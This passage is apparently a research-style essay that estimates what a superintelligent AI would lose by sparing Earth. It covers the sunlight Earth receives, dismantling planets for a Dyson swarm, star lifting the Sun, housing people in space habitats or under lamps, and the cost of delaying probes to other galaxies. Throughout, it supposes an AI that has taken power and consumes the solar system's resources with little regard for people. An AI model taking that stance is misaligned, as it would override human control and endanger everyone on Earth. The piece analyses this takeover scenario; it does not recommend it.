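| Moon | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1.7 megajoules | 5 minutes |
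| Mercury | 0.055 | 0.055 | 5.4 | 1.3 hours |
| Mars | 0.11 | 0.11 | 7.5 | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 0.82 | 0.82 | 32 | 5 days |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 38 | 7 days |
| Uranus | 14.5 | 11 to 13 | 140 | 1 year |
| Neptune | 17 | 14 to 15 | 165 | 1.4 years |
| Saturn | 95 | 17 to 32 | 380 | 18 years |
| Jupiter | 318 | 18 to 60 | 1,100 | 170 years |

Real planets are denser in the middle, so taking them apart requires somewhat more energy than the formula gives. Earth would take about seven and a half days and Jupiter probably more than 200 years. Dyson's rough estimate of 800 years for Jupiter also covered rearranging the material afterwards.

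The times in the table also assume that the AI has a finished swarm and wastes nothing. If a third of the sunlight became useful power and a tenth of that power went into lifting, each job would take 30 times as long, so Earth would take about seven months and Jupiter 5,000 years.

By these figures, Earth takes more energy per kilogram to dismantle than Mercury or the Moon, but less than the giant planets. The other rocky bodies together have 99% of Earth's mass, and taking them all apart would use about five days of the Sun's output. An AI that wanted one Earth mass of rock would do slightly better to take those bodies and leave Earth alone. It would need Earth's matter only if it wanted more rock than that.

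Once the rocky planets were used up, the next Earth mass would be harder to get, because Jupiter's heavy elements are spread through its hydrogen. *The fuzzy cores of Jupiter and Saturn* describes most of Jupiter's large, diluted core as something like "dirty hydrogen", with at most a few Earth masses of more concentrated material in the centre. Taking Jupiter apart to get 25 Earth masses of heavy elements would use about seven years of the Sun's output for each Earth mass. An AI that could separate the hydrogen deep inside the planet and leave it there might bring that down to a year or two.

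Jupiter's moons would be easier to mine than Jupiter itself, but they contain little material. The four largest together have slightly more mass than Mercury. *Formation of Water-rich Giant Planet Satellites at Decretion Disk Ice Lines* (2026) estimates that their ice and rock amount to about 1% or less, by mass, of the heavy elements inside Jupiter.

Uranus and Neptune would be much better sources than Jupiter. Getting each Earth mass of heavy elements from them would take about a month of the Sun's output. The AI would also have to bring the material closer to the Sun. On the path that uses the least energy, cargo takes about 16 years to travel from Uranus to Earth's orbit and about 31 years from Neptune.

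### How much matter a swarm needs

The mirrors' mass of 3.92 kg per square metre comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which proposes building a power source from Mercury to launch probes to every galaxy that can still be reached. Large mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. A sphere at that distance has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres, so half of Mercury's mass, 1.65 × 10²³ kg, would provide 3.92 kg per square metre. Mercury is about 70% metal, mainly iron, and an iron sheet with that mass per square metre would be half a millimetre thick.

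Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that robots could take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days. Their calculation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet, receiving about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. They assume that a third of this becomes useful power and that a tenth of the useful power, about 300 megawatts, goes into launching material. Launching a kilogram from Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the first panels could launch about 34 kg per second, or 5 million tonnes over five years. Half of that would become mirrors, enough to cover nearly 700 square kilometres.

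If turning rock into working mirrors takes five years, the mirror area would grow several hundredfold in each five-year round, and six rounds would cover the whole sphere. Most of Mercury would disappear in the last four years. Even a swarm that began with a hundredth of the power would need less than one extra round.

Heat is more likely to be the problem than growth. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman criticises how Armstrong and Sandberg's model handles heat, and Armstrong and Sandberg themselves mention worries about cooling the planet's core. Nine-tenths of the useful power in their model goes into chemical processing or losses. If all of that turned into heat on Mercury during the last four years, the planet's surface would reach about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice as hot as the Sun's surface. The AI could process the rock in orbit instead, but if even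 1% of the launch energy stayed behind as heat, the ground would average about 2,400 kelvin, hot enough to melt rock and iron. The AI would have to build enormous radiators or work more slowly, and 31 years looks too short unless it solved the heat problem.

The estimate of how much matter is needed is better supported, though it is probably too high. Armstrong and Sandberg say the most likely structure is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of stiffer struts. An iron film that thin would weigh 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg over the whole sphere. If the struts weighed twice as much as the film, the total would be about 10²¹ kg, roughly the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. The Moon has about 70 times that mass.

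The pressure of sunlight sets a rough lower limit on the mass of mirrors needed to enclose the Sun. By canmom's calculation, a mirror facing the Sun hovers if it weighs 1.53 grams per square metre, and a lighter one would blow away. A complete sphere of these mirrors at Mercury's distance would weigh 6.4 × 10¹⁹ kg, about a hundred-thousandth of Earth's mass.

Solar panels farther out would need much more material for the same power. Peters's partial sphere at 2.13 AU, which would warm Earth by less than 3 °C on his figures, would take 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon. Its panels would cover 22% of a full sphere, so they would weigh about 0.46 kg per square metre and be about 0.2 millimetres thick, roughly the thickness of an ordinary solar cell. They would weigh nearly as much as Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors but turn only 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, against their assumed 33%. Most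 of the difference comes from distance. Sunlight at 2.13 AU is 30 times weaker than at Mercury, so the same power takes 30 times the area.

Peters told pv magazine that he had looked into the materials in the solar system and found that there would be enough. That is true, but the AI would have to choose its source carefully. If rock makes up 30% of Mercury and silicon is 29% of that rock, as it is in Mercury's crust, the planet holds about 3 × 10²² kg of silicon, less than a quarter of what the partial sphere needs. Mars probably has just about enough. Earth has about seven times what the partial sphere needs, and Venus probably has nearly as much as Earth. A complete sphere of the same panels would need 5.9 × 10²³ kg, most of the silicon in Venus.

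*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021), by an Edinburgh undergraduate, is about a much smaller swarm that would power human civilisation. Smith prefers Mars to Mercury because it is easier to reach and cooler, even though collectors there need 23 times the area. He notes that iron is only 1% of Mercury's crust, since nearly all of the planet's iron is in its core. An AI would therefore have to make its first collectors on Mercury from something else, as Armstrong and Sandberg also point out.

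Smith's swarm has an area of 13.5 billion square metres. If it were a centimetre thick, taking the material evenly from Earth's land would lower the land by about a thousandth of a millimetre, not the 2.9 metres he gives as one reason for rejecting Earth as a source. He also rules out the giant planets because they have "very little metal or rock content", but they contain a large total amount even though it is a small share of their mass.

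A swarm that people or machines lived in would be far heavier. Lacki assumes that Dyson's biosphere would weigh about as much per square metre as the wall of a building, or 1,000 kg. The swarm would then have a mass of 7 Earths at Mercury's distance from the Sun and 47 at Earth's distance.

| Swarm | Distance from the Sun | Mass (kg) | Compared with Earth's mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors that hover on sunlight | 0.387 AU | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.001% |
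| Iron film with struts | 0.387 AU | about 10²¹ | 0.02% |
| Peters's partial sphere | 2.13 AU | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.2% |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors | 0.387 AU | 1.65 × 10²³ | 2.8% |
| Peters's panels over a complete sphere | 2.13 AU | 5.9 × 10²³ | 10% |
| Sphere as heavy as a building wall | 0.387 AU | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 7 times |
| Sphere as heavy as a building wall | 1 AU | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 47 times |

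Dyson's sphere, at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, avoided this problem in theory by using all of Jupiter's mass. Nearly all of its two or three metres of thickness would have been hydrogen and helium. If the builder kept only 25 Earth masses of heavy elements, the shell would have about the same mass per unit area as a 5 cm layer of rock.

### Energy-limited and matter-limited AIs

An AI that only wants as much power as possible is energy-limited. Once its collectors cover a sphere around the Sun, more matter helps little, because a thicker mirror catches no more light than a thin one. Mercury would supply enough, with Venus, Mars and the Moon to spare. The AI would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth's matter alone, apart from whatever time it lost by not using the nearest rock first.

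Sending probes to other galaxies wouldn't require Earth either. Armstrong and Sandberg's fleet of fusion-powered probes would weigh about 2 × 10¹³ kg, less than an asteroid 3 km across. They also check whether a rare element, uranium, might run out. Even if uranium makes up only one part in a hundred million of Mercury, the planet has 3 × 10¹⁵ kg of it, about 20 tonnes for every probe in their largest fleet.

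An AI harvesting the Sun with today's computers would be matter-limited, meaning it would have more energy than it could use with the matter it had. A rack of AI computers of the kind companies bought in 2025 draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes. Enough of them to use the Sun's entire output would weigh 4.5 × 10²⁴ kg, three-quarters of Earth's mass. But most of a rack is metal for cooling, wiring and support. Each chip weighs a gram or two and draws several hundred watts, so the chips alone would weigh only about 10²¹ kg. A superintelligence could presumably build computers that weigh much closer to that, but they would still need something to carry away their heat.

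It might also want matter so that it could build farther from the Sun, where its computers would run colder and do more with the same energy. If the AI spread all the rocky bodies, including Earth, over a sphere at 3.92 kg per square metre, the sphere would be at 3.3 AU and 218 kelvin. Without Earth, it would be at 2.3 AU and 259 kelvin. If its computers ran as efficiently as physics allows, the work they did would be inversely proportional to temperature, so leaving Earth out would cost the AI 16% of its computing. (Either sphere would also heat Earth from every side.)

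Leaving out half the matter reduces computing by about 16% rather than 50% because, as Wright found, doubling the computing takes 16 times as much matter. When Earth is a small share of the total matter, leaving it out reduces computing by about a quarter of that share.

Some uses of matter don't have such strongly diminishing returns. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a diamond could store 5 × 10²² bits per gram if it used two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros. For an AI that valued every extra bit equally, the loss would be proportional to the matter it gave up. Sparing Earth would barely reduce the diamond storage it could build, because Earth has so little carbon, but memory made from silicon or iron would be reduced by Earth's full share of those elements.

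The table compares the two cases, using Arnault's $170 billion again.

| Matter the AI can reach | Earth's share | Loss if more matter means colder computers | Loss if every kilogram is worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky bodies | 50% | 16%, or $27 billion | $85 billion |
| Those and the giant planets' heavy elements | 1.4% | 0.3%, or $570 million | $2.3 billion |
| All of those and the Sun's heavy elements | 0.02% | 0.005%, or $9 million | $36 million |

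Even the smallest of these figures is more than 100,000 times the $77 that represents Earth's sunlight. An AI limited by matter would therefore give up far more by leaving Earth intact than by letting sunlight reach it.

The first row would apply for only a short time. Using the Sun's full output, the AI could take Uranus and Neptune apart in about two and a half years, and Earth would then hold only 3% or 4% of the heavy elements available to the AI. Taking Saturn apart too would lower Earth's share to about 2% after 20 years. Losses and transport would make all this take much longer, so Earth could remain a large part of the AI's accessible matter for decades or centuries.

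An energy-limited AI with a complete swarm could still use Earth for spare parts, thicker shielding or a second copy of its records, so Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight applies to matter too. But Earth's matter would be worth much less to an AI that had already built its swarm from Mercury than to one looking for every kilogram of rock within reach, so a weak interest in people could more easily outweigh it.

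### Housing people in space instead

An AI limited by matter could keep people alive in space settlements instead of on Earth. In the 1970s, a NASA study group spent ten weeks designing a rotating settlement for 10,000 people. Its report, which the National Space Society publishes online, compares several shapes. In all of them, the spin substitutes for gravity by pressing people against the outer wall.

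The chosen design is a ring 830 metres in radius that would turn about once a minute. It would have about 67 square metres per person for living, working and farming. Its aluminium structure would weigh 150,000 tonnes and its air 44,000 tonnes. Its shield against cosmic rays would be 9.9 million tonnes of rock or slag, at 4.5 tonnes per square metre. The total is about 1,000 tonnes per person, and 98% of it is shielding.

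Larger or more crowded settlements would need less shielding per person because they have less outer surface per person. If people accepted half the space, weaker gravity and a faster spin, a cylinder for 110,000 people would need about 190 tonnes each. The report's figures for a 9 km cylinder housing 820,000 people add up to only about 100 tonnes each, but that seems to rest on a misprint. The report lists 23.3 million tonnes of shielding, while the cylinder's surface of 60 million square metres would need about 270 million tonnes at the usual thickness. With that correction, the cylinder weighs about 400 tonnes per person.

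Housing eight billion people in rings like the NASA group's would therefore take about 8 × 10¹⁵ kg, the mass of an asteroid about 18 km across and about a billionth of Earth's mass. That is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the mass of all the rocky bodies, which happens to be close to Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault would pay about $116 for it, compared with $85 billion for Earth.

The true figure would be somewhat higher because the designs leave out some internal structure and people would want schools, factories and parks. It is also unclear how well people would live in such places. According to the report, research at the time gave very little indication of the effects of spending many years in space. But even if each person needed a hundred times as much mass, the total would be only about a ten-millionth of Earth's mass.

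Planets use matter inefficiently because nearly all of their mass only provides gravity. Earth has nearly 12 million tonnes of mass per square metre of surface, while the ring needs about 15 tonnes per square metre of floor.

The same comparison holds for an AI that also cared about other species. To match Earth's entire surface area, land and sea, it would need habitats weighing about 8 × 10¹⁸ kg, a little over a millionth of the planet's mass. Reproducing the oceans would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water, about 0.02% of Earth's mass, and holding water kilometres deep inside spinning walls would take a great deal of extra structure. Many species would probably not survive the move. Sealed flasks of microbes and algae have lasted for years with only light from outside, but no one has yet built a sealed ecosystem that can support people on its own. When eight people lived in Biosphere 2,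 a sealed complex in Arizona, in the early 1990s, its managers had to pump in extra oxygen.

An AI that was limited by matter and only wanted to keep people alive would therefore gain a lot of material by moving them and dismantling Earth. It would first have to build homes for eight billion people, which would take time. It would leave Earth in place only if it cared about the planet or about people's wish to stay there.

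## If the Sun itself is taken apart

An AI with a finished swarm could still want more energy, and the Sun contains far more than it will ever give off as light. Taking the Sun apart for that energy would deprive Earth of all its sunlight. The energy the AI would give up to spare the planet depends on whether it kept the Sun for people's sake or gave them lamps instead.

### The energy that sunlight leaves behind

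A mass m is equivalent to an energy of mc², where c is the speed of light. The Sun's 2 × 10³⁰ kg is therefore equivalent to 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. During the 10 billion years of its stable life, it gives off about

3.83 × 10²⁶ watts × 3.2 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules,

or 0.07% of the total. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.031 atomic units and the helium atom they fuse into weighs 4.003, so fusion turns only 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy. Only the Sun's core is hot enough for fusion, and about a tenth of the Sun's mass will fuse there before its stable life ends. A tenth of 0.7% is 0.07%.

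The If Anyone Builds It supplement mentions proposals to lift matter out of the star and fuse it in power plants that would capture almost all the energy, rather than let most of it go to waste in the star's centre. That description is a little misleading, because nearly all the energy released in the centre gets out as sunlight that a swarm could catch. Only about 2% escapes as neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. The Sun does waste fuel, because most of its hydrogen never gets hot enough to fuse during its stable life.

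| What the AI does with the Sun | Share of the Sun's mass turned into energy | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Catches its light for the rest of its stable life | 0.04% | 1 |
| Catches its light until it burns out | about 0.3% | 7 |
| Fuses all its hydrogen into helium | 0.5% | 12 |
| Fuses everything into iron | 0.7% | 17 |
| Drops it into a fast-spinning black hole | up to 42% | 1,000 |
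| Turns all of it into energy | 100% | 2,500 |

The figure in the second row is larger than the first because the Sun will burn much more hydrogen as a red giant than it does now. In the simulation from *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, the Sun ends as a white dwarf, a dense burnt-out star, with 54% of its present mass. Nearly all the hydrogen in that remnant will have fused. An AI would therefore get only about two and a half times as much energy by fusing everything itself as by waiting for the red giant. If it waited, it would have to move its swarm, because the red giant would reach 0.9 AU, well past Mercury's orbit.

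Black holes offer a much larger gain. Gas spiralling into one, a process called accretion, heats up through friction and glows before it falls in. If the hole spins as fast as physics allows, the glow carries off up to 42% of the gas's mass as energy. Centauri Dreams' *Star Harvest* (2024) describes Clément Vidal's idea of "stellivores", civilisations that gradually consume a low-mass star by accretion. Accretion is common in nature, so the physics is well established, but there is no black hole near the Sun, so the AI would have to make or fetch one.

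Turning all the matter into energy is more speculative. Physicists expect very small black holes to evaporate into radiation, so an AI could in theory keep feeding one and collect what came out. But a hole that evaporated fast enough to be a useful power source would be hundreds of times narrower than a proton, which would make it very hard to feed. Part of the output would be neutrinos, which are almost impossible to catch.

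Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in her 2025 post *On Eating the Sun* that a superintelligence would want the Sun more as material for building computers than as a source of power for them. She started from a result by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who showed that a computer's total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass, limits how many calculations it can do each second. The Sun has almost all the mass within four light years. Reversible computers, which undo their own intermediate steps, need not use up much energy as they run.

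Taylor expected machines to take over at least half of the Sun's mass-energy within 10,000 years, and considered that estimate conservative. If one AI or a coordinated group were in charge, it would take the Sun because it could later turn the machines it built into other machines. If several AIs were competing, each would want the extra machines to beat the others.

Lloyd's limit is a weak guide to what anyone could build, because the one-kilogram laptop in his example reaches it only as a gas at more than half a billion degrees. Computers made of solid parts would have very little use for the Sun's hydrogen and helium, but they could use its heavy elements, which total thousands of Earth masses. The case for taking the Sun apart is stronger if the AI wants fuel.

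### Lifting matter off the Sun

David Criswell, who popularised star lifting in 1985, wanted to control and sustain the eruptions that throw gas off the Sun, and to steer the gas out over the poles. *Retaining Earth's Habitability* describes a swarm of mirrors that would focus sunlight on a small patch of the Sun until the gas there moved fast enough to escape. It also mentions a space elevator, which would need materials that nobody has invented. Readers of Taylor's post suggested scooping up gas with strong magnetic fields, spinning the Sun until it came apart, and repeatedly sending a body as heavy as Jupiter's core through the Sun's surface to drag gas away.

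Whatever the method, the energy needed to lift a kilogram from the Sun's surface is at least

GM ÷ R ≈ 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules,

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. That is about 3,000 times what it takes to lift a kilogram off Earth. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, use this formula for one version of star lifting. For another, in which a laser strengthens the solar wind, they quote an estimate by Matloff that is a hundred times higher. Both figures begin with the same digits, so one may contain a slip, but a real method could easily waste 99% of its energy.

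Star lifting would yield more energy than it used in either case. A kilogram of the Sun's gas is about 70% hydrogen, and fusing that hydrogen would release 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough to lift about 2,300 kg at the lower energy requirement and about 24 kg at the higher one. An AI could therefore fuse the first gas it lifted to power more lifting, and its operation would keep growing until it reached some other limit.

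Heat is the most likely limit. Wright estimates that pulling the Sun apart would take as much energy as it now emits in 30 million years, which matches a calculation in notes from the University of Maryland. The Sun is denser in the middle than this estimate assumes, which roughly doubles the energy needed, but the heat already in its gas would supply about half of that. So 30 million years is a fair estimate of how long an AI would need if it used only the Sun's present output and wasted none of it.

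To take the Sun apart in 10,000 years, the AI would need 3,000 times the Sun's power output for lifting alone. If only a tenth of its power went into lifting, it would need 30,000 times the Sun's output and would have to radiate 27,000 times the Sun's output as heat. Radiators at 1,000 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium, would have to cover a sphere about 25 AU in radius, which would extend beyond Uranus and enclose Earth.

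Several readers of the post doubted the timescale for similar reasons. One said that the Sun is already "eating itself" by fusion over billions of years, and that Taylor had barely argued that an AI could do it a million times faster. She replied that the AI would mostly be reshaping matter, which doesn't use it up. But the AI would still have to lift the matter, so the problem of heat remains. Another reader proposed a swarm of fusion reactors, each weighing a thousand tonnes and producing 100 billion watts, and estimated that matching the Sun's output would take about a ten-thousandth of Mercury's mass. The correct figure is about 1%, which is still a small amount of material for such an AI.

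If the AI limited its waste heat to the Sun's present output, the shade that protects Earth from an ordinary swarm would still be enough. At 10% efficiency, dismantling the Sun would then take about 270 million years. To go much faster without killing everyone, the AI would have to protect Earth from far more heat than any swarm around a shining Sun would produce.

Most published work on star lifting aims to extend the Sun's life. In the 1997 mailing-list post *Re: Set the controls for the heart of the sun*, Carl Feynman suspected that this was Criswell's aim, but said he himself wanted to shorten the Sun's life and extract as much as possible quickly. Scoggins and Kipping, who also aim to extend it, calculate that removing 2 × 10¹⁹ kg a year, about a fiftieth of the mass of Ceres, would cancel the Sun's slow brightening. By their simpler formula, this would take 0.03% of the Sun's output.

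They also conclude that the star lifting would lengthen the Sun's stable life from 10 billion years to 16 or 20 billion. That looks doubtful, because they based it on natural stars of different masses, and they note that a star stripped of its outer layers would have a more heavily burned core than a star born small. *Retaining Earth's Habitability* simulated removing two and a half times as much matter each year, and the Sun's stable life lengthened by only 400 million years. But the simulated Sun was so much dimmer that Earth stayed in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years from now instead of 1.7 billion. A modest amount of star lifting would therefore be good for Earth.

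### What it would cost to keep the Sun

If the AI left the Sun intact for Earth's sake, it could collect about 0.04% of the Sun's mass as light over the rest of the Sun's stable life. Fusing everything into iron would yield 0.7%, so the AI would be giving up about 94% of the energy. As a share of Arnault's $170 billion, that is $160 billion, compared with $77 for the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the AI could use a black hole to convert mass into energy efficiently, it would be giving up 99.9%.

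These figures wrongly treat the unburned matter as lost. The AI could catch the Sun's light for five billion years and then take the Sun apart. By then fusion would have turned only about another 6% of the Sun's mass from hydrogen into helium, and the helium would still be useful, especially to an AI with a black hole. The main loss would be the delay, because for those five billion years the AI could use the Sun's energy only as fast as the Sun released it.

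One reader of Taylor's post argued that letting the Sun burn is the irreversible choice, since the AI could always put lifted matter back. The Sun burns about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen per second, or a hundred-billionth of its mass per year. Another reader's estimate of a billionth was a hundred times too high. With a swarm in place to catch the light, little of the energy from this burning would be wasted.

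The AI could also take a small part of the Sun. A critic of Taylor's argument suggested that dismantling 0.1% of it would not affect anything on Earth, which is nearly right. The smaller Sun would be slightly dimmer and Earth slightly farther away, so Earth would lose a little under 1% of its sunlight, about as much as today's farms and forests could stand. The AI would get more than 300 Earth masses of gas, and fusing its hydrogen would release as much energy as the Sun emits in 75 million years. Leaving the other 99.9% of the Sun alone would be a loss only to an AI that had a use for more than that.

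Sending probes to other galaxies would need much less energy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that six hours of the Sun's output would launch the whole fleet. If their estimate were a hundred times too low, the launch would take 25 days of output.

### Lighting Earth with lamps

An AI that took the Sun apart could instead light Earth artificially. Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Five billion years is 1.6 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so replacing all of its sunlight for that long would take

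1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts × 1.6 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10³⁴ joules.

Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules, so the lamps would need 4.2 × 10¹⁹ kg of hydrogen, or about one part in 50 billion of the Sun's mass. If the AI could turn matter entirely into energy, it would need only 3 × 10¹⁷ kg, or about one part in 7 trillion.

Real power plants and lamps would waste some of the energy. If the plants turned 40% of the fusion energy into electricity and the lamps turned half of the electricity into light that reached Earth, only a fifth of the energy would be useful. The lamps would then need five times as much hydrogen, 2.1 × 10²⁰ kg, or about 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's mass. That much hydrogen, frozen into a ball, would be about half as wide as the Moon. The power plants would have to be far from Earth, because they and the lamps would give off four watts of heat for every watt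 of light.

| How the AI spares Earth | Share given up | Of Arnault's $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps, with matter turned entirely into light | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's mass | 3 cents |
| Lamps run on fusion, with no losses | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass | $3.60 |
| Lamps run on fusion, with four-fifths of the energy lost | 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's mass | $18 |
| Keeping the Sun instead of fusing all of it | 94% of the energy | $160 billion |
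| Keeping the Sun instead of feeding it to a black hole | 99.9% of the energy | nearly all of it |

Even with these losses, the lamps would use a smaller share of the Sun's energy than the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its light that Earth receives now, because an AI that fused all the Sun's matter would have about 17 times as much energy as the remaining sunlight would provide. Producing only the wavelengths plants use, or lighting only indoor farms, would take even less energy.

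The fuel could come from the giant planets instead of the Sun. *Retaining Earth's Habitability* proposes floating fusion reactors deep in Jupiter's atmosphere, which would beam their power to a laser array 15 km across. The array would turn the power into light with the colours of sunlight but without the most harmful ultraviolet, and mirrors would relay it to Earth. The giant planets hold enough fuel to light Earth for 9 million billion years if no energy is lost. The paper gives the reactors' fuel use as 300 kg a second, but its figure for the energy in the fuel implies about 1,300 kg.

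Making an artificial sun look like the real one is harder than making enough light. The Sun looks about half a degree wide, so a lamp at the Moon's distance would have to be about 3,600 km across to match it. For a time when Earth's rotation has slowed, the study suggests a lamp on the order of 10 km across that circles the equator and gives a 24-hour day. By the study's formula, the lamp would orbit about 20,000 km up at Earth's current rotation rate, and up to about 36,000 km up as the rotation slowed. To look as wide as the Sun, it would need to be about 190 km across at the lower height and 330 km at the higher one. It would rise in the west if it orbited in the direction Earth turns.

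### Earth's orbit as the Sun shrinks

Lamps could replace the Sun's light, but the Sun also holds Earth in its orbit. If the AI left the lifted matter inside Earth's orbit, spread evenly around the centre, the pull on Earth would stay the same and so would its orbit. If the AI took the matter farther away, Earth would drift outwards. Scoggins and Kipping show that when the loss is gradual, the Sun's mass times Earth's distance stays constant. The length of the year increases in proportion to one over the square of the Sun's mass.

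| Sun's mass left | Earth's distance | Length of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 AU | 1 year |
| 90% | 1.1 AU | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 2 AU | 4 years |
| 10% | 10 AU | 100 years |
| 1% | 100 AU | 10,000 years |

At half its mass, the Sun would give off less than a tenth of its present light and be twice as far away, so Earth would get less than a fortieth of the light it gets now. The AI would have to start using the lamps long before then, probably once it had taken about 0.1% or 0.2% of the Sun.

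If lamps lit Earth, its greater distance from the Sun would not matter much. Earth would keep turning, and the AI could move the lamps to give it seasons of the usual length. The other planets are a greater danger. They would drift outwards by the same factor as Earth, but their pull on one another would grow relative to the Sun's. When the Sun had 1% of its mass left, Jupiter would be a tenth as heavy as the Sun and could throw Earth out of its orbit, unless the AI had already taken Jupiter apart or was steering Earth.

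If Earth drifted into interstellar space, it could stay habitable for as long as someone kept its lamps fuelled. It would depend completely on whoever ran them, because the oceans would freeze over if the lamps went out for long. The Moon would go with Earth, but the tides would be smaller, since the Sun causes about a third of them, and the fortnightly cycle of stronger and weaker tides would disappear.

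### Whether people would accept a lamp

Some readers of Taylor's post thought that lighting Earth with lamps would solve the problem. One was willing to spend 0.0001% of the Sun's energy on a replacement light, over 2,000 times as much as Earth receives now, and wrote that nothing of great intrinsic value would be lost. This reader knew of no culture that had ever given up even 99% of its resources for cultural reasons, and compared people who would block the project to homeowners who stop new housing to protect their view.

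Others replied that most people want the actual Sun. The most persistent critic expected most people would still want to live on Earth in their own bodies, and thought replacing the Sun against their will would be at least as serious as building a giant glass dome over someone's land. The critic also doubted that religious authorities would accept an artificial sky, since some religions have rules about what to do at sunrise and sunset. A defender answered that people care about what the Sun provides rather than the Sun itself, and would give it up if the lamp looked the same and they became much richer. The critic did not think money would persuade them, because in a good future people on Earth would already have nearly all the material goods they wanted.

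Nobody knows who is right about what people would choose. Offering them a choice assumes they have some say, and most of the discussion was about a future that humans control. The critic said an AI that had seized power was more likely than humanity to dismantle the Sun, but doubted that it would necessarily care enough about reaching the most distant galaxies to do so.

If the AI did take the Sun apart, a weak wish to keep people alive might be enough for it to provide lamps, which would cost the equivalent of $18 from Arnault's fortune. Keeping the Sun because people love it would cost the equivalent of between $160 billion and nearly his whole fortune, or require a very long wait, and the AI would need to care about much more than people's survival.

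## Delay as a cost

Sparing Earth would deprive the AI of light and matter from the solar system, and it would also slow the AI down while galaxies move out of reach. The AI would give up the oceans as coolant, the biosphere as fuel, and rock that it could turn into probes to other stars, as Soares and Yudkowsky point out in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*.

Comparing the loss from delay with the loss of Earth's sunlight requires knowing how many galaxies each year of delay would put out of reach and how many years of delay sparing Earth would cause. Astronomers know the first number fairly well, but nobody knows the second.

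### How fast galaxies leave our reach

The universe's expansion is accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the farthest galaxies it could ever reach are now 16.5 billion light years away, a limit astronomers call the event horizon. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, according to the encyclopedia chapter *The Expanding Universe* (2025).

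A beam that left a year later would trail the first one all the way and end up short of it by what is now one light year. The radius of the reachable universe therefore shrinks by one light year every year. For small changes, a sphere's volume shrinks three times as fast as its radius in proportion, so

yearly loss = 3 × 1 light year ÷ 16.5 billion light years ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. He estimates that there are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, and that about three leave each year.

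Other estimates fall on either side of Ord's. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which implies a loss of less than one part in a billion per year. But Bostrom was considering starlight that goes unused, and he based the comparison on galaxies lasting billions of years. A wiki article on the EA Forum argues that since the cosmos is about 10 billion years old, we shouldn't expect to lose more than about one part in 10 billion per year. Ord's figure is nearly twice that, but it is the best one to use here because only his comes from the expansion of the universe.

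Stars would also burn some of their fuel before a delayed AI reached them. If the AI could use only starlight, it would lose about another one part in 10 billion per year of delay for stars like the Sun, and less for dimmer stars, which last longer. But Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, so an AI that could get energy by dropping matter into black holes would lose very little this way.

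Real probes would be slower than light. Ord finds that the proportion of reachable galaxies lost to delay is nearly the same at any speed above 2% of the speed of light, but slower probes can reach far fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg, who count only bright galaxies, estimate that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.1 billion of them, and probes launched at 50% could reach 116 million. At Ord's rate, the faster fleet would lose three-quarters of a galaxy for each year of delay, and the slower fleet would lose one galaxy for about every 47 years of delay.

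All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Ord explains that if it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, the number of galaxies within reach would be unlimited, and a delay would lose none of them. If it grew stronger, it could eventually tear the universe apart, and an AI would have a much stronger reason to hurry. When Ord wrote, measurements matched constant dark energy to within about 10% but couldn't rule out the alternatives.

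### A week, a year and thirty years

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost | Of Arnault's $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.06 | 59 cents |
| A year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | $31 |
| Thirty years | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 90 | $930 |

A delay of two and a half years would lose the same fraction as giving up Earth's share of the Sun's light, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or $77. In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gives a month as a probable upper limit on the delay and thinks more than a year very unlikely. A month's delay would lose 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or $2.60. His claim that the loss is well under a billionth holds for a month or a year, since losing a billionth would take five and a half years.

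But the $77 and the $31 are measured against different totals. Ord estimates that the stars in the reachable universe give off 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, about 10²⁰ times as much as the Sun, so the same losses are very different shares of each total.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's light over the next five billion years | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ |
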